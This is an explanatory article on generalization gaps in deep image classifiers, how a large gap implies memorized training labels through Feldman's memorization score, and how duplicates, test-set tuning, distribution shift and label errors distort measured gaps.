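# Large generalization gaps in deep learning and the memorization of training labels

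## What is a generalization gap, and how large do the gaps of deep networks get?

The generalization gap of a machine-learning model is the difference between its accuracy on the examples it learned from and its accuracy on new examples of the same kind. Deep neural networks, the layered models behind most current image and text recognition, often have wide gaps. For example, a network may correctly classify nearly all of its training images but only two-thirds of new ones. A gap that wide means the network fitted many labels it could not have predicted from the rest of its data. Researchers call this memorizing the labels, and they disagree about how much of this memorization a network can avoid and still be accurate.

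### Accuracy on old and new examples

A labelled dataset is a collection of inputs, such as photographs, each paired with a label, such as "cat". A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. To build one, engineers take a network with many adjustable values, called parameters, and run an algorithm that changes them step by step until the network's outputs agree with the labels in the training set. They keep a separate test set out of this process. Accuracy is the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly, and error is the rest, so 80% accuracy means 20% error.

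Comparing the two sets makes sense only under an assumption, which textbooks abbreviate as "i.i.d.": every example in both sets comes independently from one and the same probability distribution. Write h for the trained classifier, n for the number of training examples, and P for the distribution. Then

gap = (training examples that h labels correctly) / n − Pr[h(x) = y],

where (x, y) is a fresh example from P. Nobody knows P, so accuracy on the test set stands in for the probability on the right. The result is in percentage points.

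Under the i.i.d. assumption, a large gap arises because the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to suit the particular examples in the training set. If someone fixed the classifier before collecting any data, its training and test accuracy would estimate the same number and differ only by chance. A large gap cannot come from harder test images, because both sets are drawn from the same distribution.

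In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network trained on only 12 noisy images to tell plus signs from circles classifies all 12 correctly. On 150 images held out of training, it classifies 109 correctly, or 72.7%. The generalization gap is 100 − 72.7 = 27.3 percentage points.

### A small gap is not the same as a good model

Test accuracy equals training accuracy minus the gap, so the gap alone does not determine how good a model is. A classifier with 60% training accuracy and 59% test accuracy has a gap of one point and gets 41 of every 100 new examples wrong. Another with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy has a gap of twenty points but gets only 20 wrong. The second classifier is better for labeling new examples despite its larger gap, and it may well be the best that anyone can train on the available data.

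Sometimes the gap and the test error fall together. Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, trained two kinds of network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with several training algorithms each. For a small vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into patches and relates the patches to each other), a standard algorithm gave 92.41% training accuracy and 74.26% validation accuracy. Their best algorithm gave 89.84% and 80.23%, which reduced the gap from about 18 points to under 10. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network of 50 layers, the most accurate version did not have the smallest gap. It reached 78.55% validation accuracy with a gap of 15.1 points, while the version with the smallest gap, 14.7 points, reached 77.99%.

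### Overfitting, interpolation and memorized labels

The older advice for fitting a model was to use fewer parameters than data points. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) recount in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* that people expected a model with more parameters to fit its training points exactly and then fail on new data. Modern networks have far more parameters than data points, which is called overparameterization. For example, the ResNet-18 (an 18-layer relative of ResNet-50) that Zhouluo (2026) trained for *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities* has 11.2 million parameters for 50,000 training images, or more than 220 parameters per image.

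An overparameterized network can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. Fitting all of them is called interpolation. Large datasets always contain some mistakes, such as a wolf labelled "husky", and a network with 100% training accuracy reproduces them. Overparameterized networks can even fit random labels.

"Overfitting" is a looser term. In everyday use, a model overfits when it follows the chance details of its training data so closely that it does worse on new data than a less closely fitted model would. The network with 12 images overfit in this sense. Its validation loss, a penalty that grows as the network puts more confidence in wrong answers, reached its lowest value of 0.456 on the 277th pass through the data and rose to 0.573 by the 400th, so stopping earlier would have given a lower loss. Many writers also use "overfitting" for any large gap, which is a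 weaker claim. A network with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy overfits in the everyday sense only if some less closely fitted network would have beaten 80%, and we can't tell that from the gap alone.

Memorizing a label is more specific and concerns one example at a time. Informally, Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calls a label memorized if the trained model gives it to the example, but a model trained by the same algorithm on the same data without that example probably would not. Suppose two training photographs are labelled "bird". One shows a sparrow on a branch, like hundreds of others in the set. If it is removed and the network is retrained, the new network will almost certainly still label it "bird", because it has learned from the other sparrows. The second photograph shows a heron from directly below, a dark cross against a white sky, and resembles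 nothing else in the set except some aeroplanes. A network trained without it will probably label it "aeroplane". If the original network labelled it "bird", it did so only because the photograph and its label were in the training set.

Both photographs count equally towards training accuracy, so we can't tell from a score of 100% how many labels are like the heron's. The network can memorize a label without storing the picture, since it only has to adjust its parameters enough to get that one answer right.

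### Gaps on four standard datasets

Most published generalization gaps were measured on a few image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in ten classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 pixels square, with 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet is larger, and researchers usually use its validation set as the test set.

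The figures in the table are all from 2026. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a ViT-B/32 vision transformer (base size, with patches 32 pixels wide) on ImageNet. *GradAttn* (2026) compares a ResNet-18 with new designs on several datasets. It reports the gap and the test accuracy, and the training accuracy below is their sum. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, report test errors but not training accuracies. The test error is still an upper limit on the gap, because training accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

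| Dataset | Network | Year | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 2026 | at most 100 | 99.4 | at most 0.6 | Göring and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 2026 | about 98.6 | 92.1 | 6.5 | *GradAttn* |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 2026 | above 97.5 | 54.7 | about 43 | Zhouluo |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 2026 | at most 100 | 78.8 | at most 21.2 | Göring and colleagues |
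| CIFAR-100 | Fully connected | 2026 | up to 95.5 | 26.5 | about 69 | Zhouluo |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 2026 | about 93 | about 67 | about 26 | Becker and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ViT-S/16, standard training | 2026 | 92.41 | 74.26 | 18.15 | Zhong and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, standard training | 2026 | 93.33 | 77.35 | 15.98 | Zhong and colleagues |

The two fully connected networks have the simplest design, with three hidden layers and no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They fit their training sets nearly as well as the other networks but generalize far worse. Their gaps are approximate because the highest training accuracy and the best test accuracy may come from different points in training.

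The gap depends on the training recipe as well as the network. Zhouluo's ResNet-18 reached only 60.0% on the CIFAR-100 test set, against 78.8% for the one in the table. Zhouluo had left out the usual aids, such as randomly cropping and flipping the training images, to study the effect of data and architecture alone. A gap reported for "a ResNet-18" is therefore imprecise unless the training data and recipe are also given.

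### Why more classes widen the gap

Training accuracy hardly varies across the table. Every network with a listed training accuracy fits more than 92% of its training labels, whether there are ten classes or a thousand. Test accuracy does vary, and two things lower it as the number of classes grows.

One reason the gap grows with the number of classes is that the task gets harder. With K equally common classes, a network that fits every training label but guesses at random on new images has a gap of 100 − 100/K points, which is 50 points for two classes, 90 for ten and 99 for a hundred. Real networks do much better than guessing, but more classes also give them more ways to be wrong. In CIFAR-100 they have to tell maples from oaks, while CIFAR-10 has broader classes such as trucks and frogs.

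The other is that a dataset of fixed size has fewer examples of each class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500. A set of 5,000 dog pictures probably includes several of a dog seen from behind in snow, so a new picture of that sort would resemble some of the training images, but a set of 500 may include only one or none.

Zhouluo's experiments let us roughly separate the two effects, because they include smaller training sets cut from the full ones. ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 64.0% with 5,000 training images to 85.6% with all 50,000. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 28.1% to 60.0%. The difference in accuracy between the two full datasets was more than 25 points, but it was only four points (64.0% and 60.0%) between the runs with about 500 images per class, which used 5,000 images of CIFAR-10 and all 50,000 of CIFAR-100.

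That comparison favors the hundred-class task somewhat, because the network had ten times as many images in total from which to learn edges and textures. Zhouluo also ran each setting only once and reported the best test result during training, so a difference of a point or two means little. With about 500 images per class, the fully connected network scored 43.3% on ten classes but 26.5% on a hundred, so the number of classes itself hurts that network considerably. For the ResNet, having few images per class seems to be the larger part of the problem.

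*GradAttn* has the most extreme contrast for a single architecture. Its ResNet-18 had a gap of 5.86 points on PCam, a two-class medical dataset, and 6.52 on CIFAR-10, but 65.77 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes and 500 training images in each. The gaps in the table for the full ImageNet are smaller, even though it has five times as many classes. Its larger number of training images per class, about 1,280, and their much higher resolution may help explain this, but the networks and training recipes differ too much to credit the data alone.

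### Where the figure of twenty points comes from

Discussions of memorization often treat a gap of twenty percentage points as large. The figure goes back to a remark in Feldman's paper about which kind of fitting had lacked an explanation. If a model does about as well on new data as on its training data, its success on the training data is not puzzling. That success needs explaining only when the model fits its training labels much better than it predicts new ones, or in Feldman's words, when the gap "is large (often > 20%)", where the percent sign means percentage points.

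The remark describes common practice. Feldman gives no experiment to support the number, and none of the paper's theorems uses it. The number is consistent with an earlier passage, where Feldman writes that deep networks typically have training accuracy of 95–100% and often have test accuracy of 50–80%. Those ranges imply gaps of 15 to 50 points. The share of labels that a network must have memorized rises gradually with the gap, with no jump at 20 points.

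"Often" still holds in 2026, with some qualification. Gaps of this size are common where data are scarce. *Comparative Analysis of Vision Transformer, Convolutional, and Hybrid Architectures* (2025) covers networks that classify mental health from images of activity recordings. One of them, the older convolutional network VGG16, levelled off at 97–99% training accuracy and 75–78% validation accuracy, a gap of roughly 19 to 24 points. On ImageNet, the best training recipes now produce gaps well below 20 points. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% test accuracy for a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, so its gap is at most 14 points. Becker and colleagues used a much simpler recipe for their ViT-B/32, which had a gap of about 26 points. They trained it for 90 passes through the data, and the only augmentation they list is flipping images.

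## Why does a large gap mean that training labels were memorized?

Suppose a network labels every training image correctly but only 80% of new ones. Under the i.i.d. assumption, a network that had never seen the training labels would have labeled about 80% of the training images correctly, so the other 20 points come from having seen the labels. Feldman made this argument precise by giving each training example a memorization score and relating the average score to the gap.

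### The memorization score

Take a training set S of n examples, where example i is an input xᵢ with its label yᵢ. Write A for the training algorithm, including the network's architecture and all the settings of the training run. The memorization score of example i is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for h trained on S without example i].

*What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) calls the two probabilities the in-sample accuracy and the out-of-sample accuracy of the example. The data are fixed in both, so the randomness comes from training. The algorithm starts from random parameter values and goes through the images in random order, so two runs on the same data give networks that may disagree about a hard image. In-sample accuracy is the share of runs that produce a network that classifies the example correctly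 when it is in the training set, and out-of-sample accuracy is the share when it is not. A difference between just one network of each kind might come only from the random start.

If every network trained with the photo of a heron from below answers "bird", and one in ten of those trained without it does, the photo's score is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The sparrow on a branch might score 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, because 99% of networks trained without it would still get it right. An example that networks get wrong whether or not they trained on it scores 0, however odd it is, because they didn't memorize its label.

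An example's memorization score is the chance that a network mislabels it when it is left out of the training set, minus the chance when it is included. Large networks fit nearly every training label, so they rarely mislabel an included example, and the score is roughly the chance of error when the example is left out. If a network would mislabel the heron 90% of the time without training on it, the network can label it correctly at least 95% of the time after training on it only if the heron's score is at least 0.85.

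Scores range from −1 to 1. A negative score means that training on an example makes the network less likely to get that example right, which Feldman does not expect of most practical algorithms. Calling a label "memorized" requires choosing a threshold. Feldman suggests 0.5, while *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) uses 0.25. Some researchers call any training label that the network fits "memorized", which would include the sparrow's label.

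### Why the average score equals the gap

Averaging the scores over the training set gives

average score = average in-sample accuracy − average out-of-sample accuracy.

The average in-sample accuracy is the training accuracy, averaged over runs. It equals 1 minus the training error.

The expected out-of-sample accuracy is an average over random draws of the whole dataset S from the distribution P. The examples are drawn independently, so example i is a new example from P for a network trained on the other n − 1. Its expected out-of-sample accuracy is therefore the expected accuracy on new examples after training on n − 1 examples, or 1 minus the expected error. This holds for every i, so it also holds for the average over i.

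Subtracting one from the other cancels the 1s and leaves

E[average score] = E[error on fresh examples after training on n − 1 examples] − E[training error on n examples],

where E means the expectation over datasets. The right-hand side is the expected generalization gap, except that the error on fresh examples belongs to a network trained on one example fewer. Feldman puts the effect of that missing example at typically less than 1/n, which is 0.002 percentage points for a training set of 50,000. (Feldman's Lemma 4.2 prints the two error terms in the opposite order. That would give a negative average to any network that does better on its training data than on new data, and the paper's introduction states the relation correctly.)

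The derivation assumes nothing about neural networks, and the identity holds for any training algorithm and any distribution. We can check the identity with random labels. With K equally likely classes, no algorithm can predict a left-out label correctly more than 1/K of the time on average, so one that fits every training label has an average score of 1 − 1/K. For ten classes, this is 0.9, which matches the 90-point gap of a network that fits its training labels and guesses on everything else.

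### Leave-one-out accuracy and stability

The average out-of-sample accuracy is an old quantity in statistics called leave-one-out accuracy. According to *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi, 2022), it is usually used to estimate performance on new data when there is too little data to set aside a test set. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) likewise treats each training point as a held-out set of one.

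The nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image, shows why training accuracy alone is a poor guide to accuracy on new images. Every training image is its own nearest neighbour, so training accuracy is 100% as long as no two identical images have different labels. Leave-one-out error is more informative because it measures how often the nearest *other* training image has a different label. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) notes that for methods of this kind the leave-one-out error provably estimates the expected prediction error, while the training error need not reflect it.

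For kernel methods, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples, Bachmann and colleagues give a formula that needs no retraining. With numerical targets and a squared penalty for errors,

left-out error on example i = (training error on example i) / (1 − Aᵢᵢ),

where Aᵢᵢ (unrelated to the algorithm A) is the weight of the example's own label in the prediction for that example. If Aᵢᵢ is 0.9, a training error of 0.08 becomes an error of 0.8 once the example is left out. The method had fitted the label mostly by copying it. Very wide networks trained in small steps behave much like kernel methods, so the formula describes them approximately as well.

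Learning theorists call an algorithm stable if removing one training example changes its output little. Feldman's measure of leave-one-out stability is the absolute difference between the algorithm's accuracy on an example when that example is in the training set and when it is left out, averaged over examples and datasets. Low values mean a stable algorithm. The memorization score is the same difference with its sign kept, so its expected average can't exceed this measure. An expected gap of 20 points therefore means that removing an example changes the chance of getting it right by at least about 0.20 on average.

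### How many labels does a gap of twenty points imply?

An average score of 0.20 can arise in very different ways. For example, a classifier that gets 80% of both training and new images right could be given a lookup table with the labels of its training images. Training accuracy would rise to 100% and test accuracy would stay at 80%. If removing one image from the training set barely affects the underlying classifier, about a fifth of the training labels score 1 and the rest score 0.

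If networks instead fit all their training labels but err at random on new images, misclassifying each image in a fifth of runs, every training label scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.20. The gap is again 20 points, but no label passes the threshold of 0.25, let alone 0.5.

The average does set a minimum on how many examples have at least a modest score. Let g be the average, t a threshold below 1, and p the share of examples that score t or more. Those examples score at most 1 each, and all the others score less than t, so

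g ≤ p × 1 + (1 − p) × t, which rearranges to p ≥ (g − t) / (1 − t).

For g = 0.20 and t = 0.10, the share is at least 0.10/0.90, or 11%. At a threshold of 0.20 or more, the formula gives zero or less, so it sets no useful minimum. The table lists the minimum share for some larger gaps. The last row matches the fully connected network on CIFAR-100.

| Gap (points) | Share scoring at least 0.10 | Share scoring at least 0.25 | Share scoring at least 0.50 |
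|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 30 | 22% | 7% | no guarantee |
| 50 | 44% | 33% | no guarantee |
| 69 | 66% | 59% | 38% |

A gap of 20 points therefore implies a substantial total amount of memorization. Feldman's stronger claim, that a large gap means many labels are memorized, also depends on how the memorization scores are distributed across examples, which has to be measured.

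### What the measured scores look like

Feldman and Zhang estimated the scores on CIFAR-100 by training 4,000 ResNet-50 networks, each on a random 70% of the training images. The networks averaged 72.3% test accuracy, so their gap was at most 27.7 points. For a gap of that size, the formula implies that at least 3.6% of the 50,000 examples, or about 1,800, score 0.25 or more. They estimated that 18,099 examples, or 36%, scored above 0.25.

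On ImageNet, about 32% of examples had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. Networks trained on the full ImageNet training set had about 73% test accuracy, so the gap was at most about 27 points, which is too small to guarantee that any example scores that high. MNIST had far less memorization, as its tiny gap would suggest. Feldman and Zhang attribute this to the small variation among handwritten digits and the large number of examples per class.

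The memorization scores of real networks are closer to those of the lookup table than to those of the haphazard networks. Lukasik and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on several image datasets and found that most examples score near 0 or near 1, a pattern that was stronger in larger networks. When scores cluster this way, a gap of 20 points means that roughly a fifth of the labels are strongly memorized.

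Their results also illustrate the identity as networks grow. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose with depth up to a 20-layer ResNet because in-sample accuracy rose faster than out-of-sample accuracy. By then in-sample accuracy had reached about 100%. Out-of-sample accuracy kept improving in deeper networks, so the average score fell slightly, but the share of examples with scores close to 1 kept growing. The deeper networks therefore memorized less on average but memorized more labels almost completely, and the gap reflects only the average.

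Training on more classes also raises the scores. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) computed scores for the images in the first ten classes of CIFAR-100, using training sets with 10, 20, 50 or all 100 classes. The increase was most visible near 1. They suggest that a network of fixed size has to learn more general features to separate more classes, and that these features cover fewer of the unusual images. The task also becomes harder, which probably contributes by lowering out-of-sample accuracy.

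### When a gap is not memorization

The identity needs training and test examples from the same distribution. Without that, the measured gap has two parts:

gap = (training accuracy − leave-one-out accuracy) + (leave-one-out accuracy − test accuracy).

The first bracket is the average memorization score. The second is close to zero on average under the i.i.d. assumption, but it can be large if the test examples come from a different distribution than the training examples. For example, a classifier trained on daytime photographs and tested on nighttime ones may have a large gap without having memorized anything.

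In *Anatomy of a failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks to find tumours in small image tiles of prostate tissue, using either ordinary colour images of stained tissue or infrared images of the same tissue. No patient had tiles in both the training set and the test set. The generalization gap was 6.2 points for the stained images and 11.2 for the infrared ones. To compare memorization, they removed the hardest 5% of the training tiles, retrained, and checked how much accuracy on those tiles fell. By this measure, the infrared networks memorized 4.9 points less than the stained-image networks, despite their larger gap.

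Oh and colleagues think the infrared networks relied on misleading patterns shared by many training tiles. A network trained without some of those tiles can still learn such a pattern and label the missing tiles correctly, but the pattern fails on new patients. Because the data were split by patient, a test tile has no neighbours from the same patient in the training set, but a left-out training tile may. Applying the identity would require leaving out whole patients. The evidence is only suggestive, because the uncertainty ranges of the two gaps overlap and the memorization test covered only the hardest tiles.

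The left-out example must also be new to every part of the network. In another experiment on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang trained a ResNet-50 on all 50,000 images, then kept all but the last layer, which they retrained on random subsets. Test accuracy was 75.8%, but only 38 examples scored above 0.25. The images left out of the subsets had already shaped the earlier layers, so accuracy on them didn't measure performance on new images.

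Even when these conditions hold, the identity applies to an average over datasets and may not hold for a single dataset. Suppose coin flips decide the labels of 100 examples, and a learner always answers with the more common label in its training set, choosing at random if there is a tie. If the labels split 50–50, the learner gets half of its training examples and half of any new ones right, so the gap is zero. But removing any example puts the other label in the majority, so the learner gets the removed example wrong, and every label has a score of 0.5. Ties occur in about 8% of datasets. In the rest, removing one example never changes the answer, so every score is 0 even though training accuracy is above 50%. Over all datasets, the average score and the average gap are both about 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

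Statisticians debate how well leave-one-out accuracy estimates performance on new data, as Bachmann and colleagues note. For large image datasets, test accuracy seems to depend little on which examples are sampled for training. It varied by only about 0.3 points across Feldman and Zhang's 4,000 networks, although the heavy overlap between their training subsets would hide some of the variation.

### Small gaps can hide memorized examples

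If no score is negative, the share of examples scoring t or more is at most g/t. With 50,000 training examples and a gap of one percentage point, up to 1,000 examples could score 0.5 or more, or up to 500 labels could be completely memorized. This is a small share of the dataset, but it could include someone's medical record. If some scores are negative, they could cancel positive ones in the average, so even more labels could be memorized at the same gap. Language models can also have small gaps and still memorize particular passages.

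Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, distinguish memorization from overfitting. They studied networks that learn which images are likely, without labels, and adapted Feldman's score to measure how much more likely an image becomes when it is in the training data. Overfitting from training too long is global and appears as a gap between training and test performance, whereas memorization can be local. Where the data are sparse, a single image may account for nearly all the probability that the network assigns to the region around it. They found that memorization can begin early in training, so stopping before a gap opens does not rule it out.

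### Is the gap an outdated measure of memorization?

Several older papers defined memorization as the generalization gap. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) write in *SoK*, a survey of memorization research, that this definition "now appears dated". They give three reasons: memorizing some examples can improve performance on new data, an average can't show which examples a network memorized, and memorization usually starts before overfitting.

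The first and third reasons count against equating memorization with overfitting, but not against using the gap to measure total memorization. A gap of 20 points means an average memorization score of about 0.20, however accurate the network is on new data.

The gap is almost no help to a hospital that wants to know whether a network memorized a particular patient's diagnosis, or to an engineer looking for mislabelled images. Both need scores for individual examples, which take many training runs to estimate. Measuring the gap takes only one trained network and a test set, so it is still a way to find out with little compute how much memorization there is, before doing the extra runs needed to identify the memorized examples.

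## How is the gap measured, and what can distort it?

Careless measurement can change the gap by several points. Flaws in the dataset can change it by more, in either direction.

### The procedure

1. Fix the weights. Decide in advance which version of the network to score, normally the one from the last training step, and stop updating it.
2. Switch off everything that makes training artificially hard. This includes dropout, which silences random units, and augmentation, which crops, flips or blends the images. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, should use its stored averages instead of those of the current batch.
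3. Score every training image and every test image once, with the same resizing, cropping and colour scaling, and subtract. The test set must have played no part in training or in the choice of settings.
4. Train the network again from several random seeds and repeat the first three steps.
5. Report the average gap with an interval.

The interval has to account for the random sampling of test images. If a network has true accuracy p and the test set has m images, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/m). For 76% accuracy on 10,000 images, this is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 10,000) = 0.0043, or 0.43 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a network with 100% training accuracy has a gap of 24 ± 0.8 points. Training accuracy adds no sampling error, because the gap is defined for this training set and step 3 measures accuracy on every image in it.

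Small test sets give much less precise estimates of the gap. The network that learned plus signs and circles from 12 images had a gap of 27.3 points on 150 test images. The standard error of that estimate is 3.6 points, so the true gap could easily be anywhere from 20 to 34 points.

Using more seeds averages out the randomness in training but not in the choice of test images, because all the seeds share the same test set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, varied both. They trained each of eight architectures 30 times on CIFAR-10, with a new data split and new settings for each run. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.21 to 0.29 points, depending on the architecture. On RTE, a text dataset with only 2,767 examples, it was 1.75 to 2.73 points.

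### Why the training log is not enough

Most training software prints a training accuracy after each pass through the data. This figure usually understates how well the final network fits its training set, and so understates the gap.

The training accuracy logged during a pass can differ from the final network's accuracy, partly because the weights change during the pass. If accuracy climbs from 88% to 92%, the log shows about 90%, although the network at the end scores 92%. This difference shrinks late in training, when the weights hardly move. Augmentation and dropout affect the logged accuracy throughout training, because it is measured on distorted images with part of the network switched off. With strong augmentation, the logged training accuracy can even be lower than the test accuracy, which makes the gap appear negative.

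Mixup makes the log even harder to interpret. It blends two training images and their labels, so an image that is 60% cat and 40% dog has no single correct class. Becker and colleagues dealt with this by running one more pass over the unblended training images after training, without updating the weights.

### Gaps in accuracy and gaps in loss

Many papers plot the gap in loss instead. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It depends on confidence as well as on whether the answer is right, so the gap in loss can behave very differently from the gap in accuracy.

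The gap in loss can grow while the gap in accuracy stays the same. Suppose a network classifies all its training images and 80% of its test images correctly, and gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. Its cross-entropy loss is 0.105 on the training set and 0.545 on the test set, a gap of 0.44. If more training moves those probabilities to 0.99 and 0.001 without changing any predictions, the loss gap grows to 1.38, but the accuracy gap is still 20 points. A loss gap also has no upper limit and doesn't translate into a number of labels, so the accuracy gap is the one to compare with memorization scores.

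### Images that appear in both sets

If a test image is nearly a copy of a training image, a network that has memorized the training image's label can classify the test image correctly. Near-duplicates therefore raise test accuracy and make the gap look smaller.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for them in CIFAR. They used a trained network's features to find the most similar training image for each test image, and one person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest. They counted identical images, differently processed versions of one photograph, and different photographs that look the same at first glance. In CIFAR-100, 891 of the 10,000 test images had a duplicate in the training set, and in CIFAR-10 286 did. (Their headline figures of 10% and 3.3% also include duplicates within the test set.)

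A ResNet-110 got only 2.9% of the duplicated CIFAR-100 test images wrong, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source. The average error of six networks rose by 2.73 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.41 points on CIFAR-10. A 24-point gap on CIFAR-100 would therefore be closer to 27 points on the cleaned test set. Some of this rise may have occurred because the new images were harder to classify. The ResNet-110's error rose by 3.2 points with the replacements, but deleting the 891 duplicates would have raised it by only about 2.3. Near-duplicates also complicate experiments on which training images help with which test images.

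In ImageNet, exact duplicates have the opposite effect. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that 797 of the 50,000 validation images also occur in the training set, pixel for pixel, but under a different label. A network that memorized the training label will get the validation copy wrong. Removing the copies raised the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, from 85.56% to 86.51%. It also added 0.66 points for OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text and had no special training on ImageNet's labels. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from images that fit several classes rather than from memorization. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) identifies 11 exact copies whose labels agree, and both ResNets it tested got all 11 right.

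Specialized datasets can also have near-duplicates across the training and test sets. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), networks that identified malware families from images of program files were right on 94.1% to 100% of the test images that had a near-duplicate in the training set. These accuracies can exaggerate the benefit of duplication, because the families with many near-duplicates may be easier to identify anyway. A fair comparison with test images that have no near-duplicate in training has to use the same mix of families.

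### Choosing settings on the test set

Researchers try many settings, such as the size of the training steps, and keep the best. If they choose by test accuracy, the chosen model's score is partly luck on those test images, which also makes the gap look smaller. Choosing this way is common on ImageNet, where the official test labels are secret and the validation set often serves for both tuning and the final result.

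Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to measure how much choosing settings on the test set raises the test score. In each run, they tried 30 random settings and compared the one that scored best on a separate validation set with the one that scored best on the test set. Choosing on the test set added 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 to 2.8 points on three small text tasks. For 35 of the 40 combinations of network and dataset, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. On another set of CIFAR-10-style images, the gain was indistinguishable from noise.

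Random search is a mild form of tuning, though. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks. At the 90th percentile, the attacks inflated scores by an average of 4.14 points when the leaderboard gave a single score and 8.36 points when it gave feedback on several criteria. Ordinary research is less adversarial, and heavily reused test sets often stay useful for longer than worst-case theory suggests, according to evidence reviewed in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026).

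### New test sets and distribution shift

The best-known check on a decade of such tuning used new test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original instructions for building CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as closely as they could, and gathered 2,000 and 10,000 new images respectively. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. A ResNet-152, for example, fell from 78.3% to 67.0% on ImageNet, so its gap would be 11.3 points wider if measured on the new images.

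"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" divides the drop in accuracy from an old test set to a new one into three parts: past tuning on the old test set, a difference between the distributions the two sets were drawn from, and chance. The paper uses "generalization gap" only for the part due to chance, which is much narrower than the usual meaning. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for at most about one percentage point either way.

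The more accurate networks lost less accuracy on the new test sets. Each additional point on the old test set went with 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. If tuning were the main cause of the drop, the newer networks should have lost the most, since they came out of more rounds of tuning. Tuning may still have had an effect that is the same for every network, but a shift in the distribution is the more likely explanation.

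Even a subtle shift in the test data can change measured accuracy. Recht and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each candidate image showed its class, and called the share who said yes the image's selection frequency. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set, with average selection frequencies of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. Average accuracy on these versions was 11.8 points lower, 3.2 points lower and 2.1 points higher, respectively, than on the original validation set. The images in all three versions came from the same website, and the team had removed the wrong labels it found.

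The first version was supposed to match the original validation set, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* why it did not. With only about ten workers per image, selection frequencies are noisy. The new candidates came from a pool with many poor images, so a given high score was more often due to luck for a new candidate than for an original image, which had already passed a screening. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

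Even the standard ImageNet split is not quite i.i.d. Kisel and colleagues note that ImageNet's creators collected the validation images up to three years after the training images. The "canoe" class has mostly canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set, and 34 of the 50 "planetarium" validation images show one building in Buenos Aires. The gap on ImageNet therefore partly reflects differences between the two sets, not only memorization.

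### Wrong labels in the test set

If a test image of a wolf is labeled "husky", a network that answers "wolf" is marked wrong. Random labeling errors like this lower the measured test accuracy and widen the gap.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged image to five crowd workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. This gave error rates of 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.85% for CIFAR-100 and 5.83% for ImageNet. Experts then checked some ImageNet images that the algorithm had not flagged and rejected 16% of their labels, which suggests that ImageNet's total error rate is closer to 20%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole ImageNet validation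 set and put the error rate at about 12%. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, so the error rate depends on which labels are accepted as correct.

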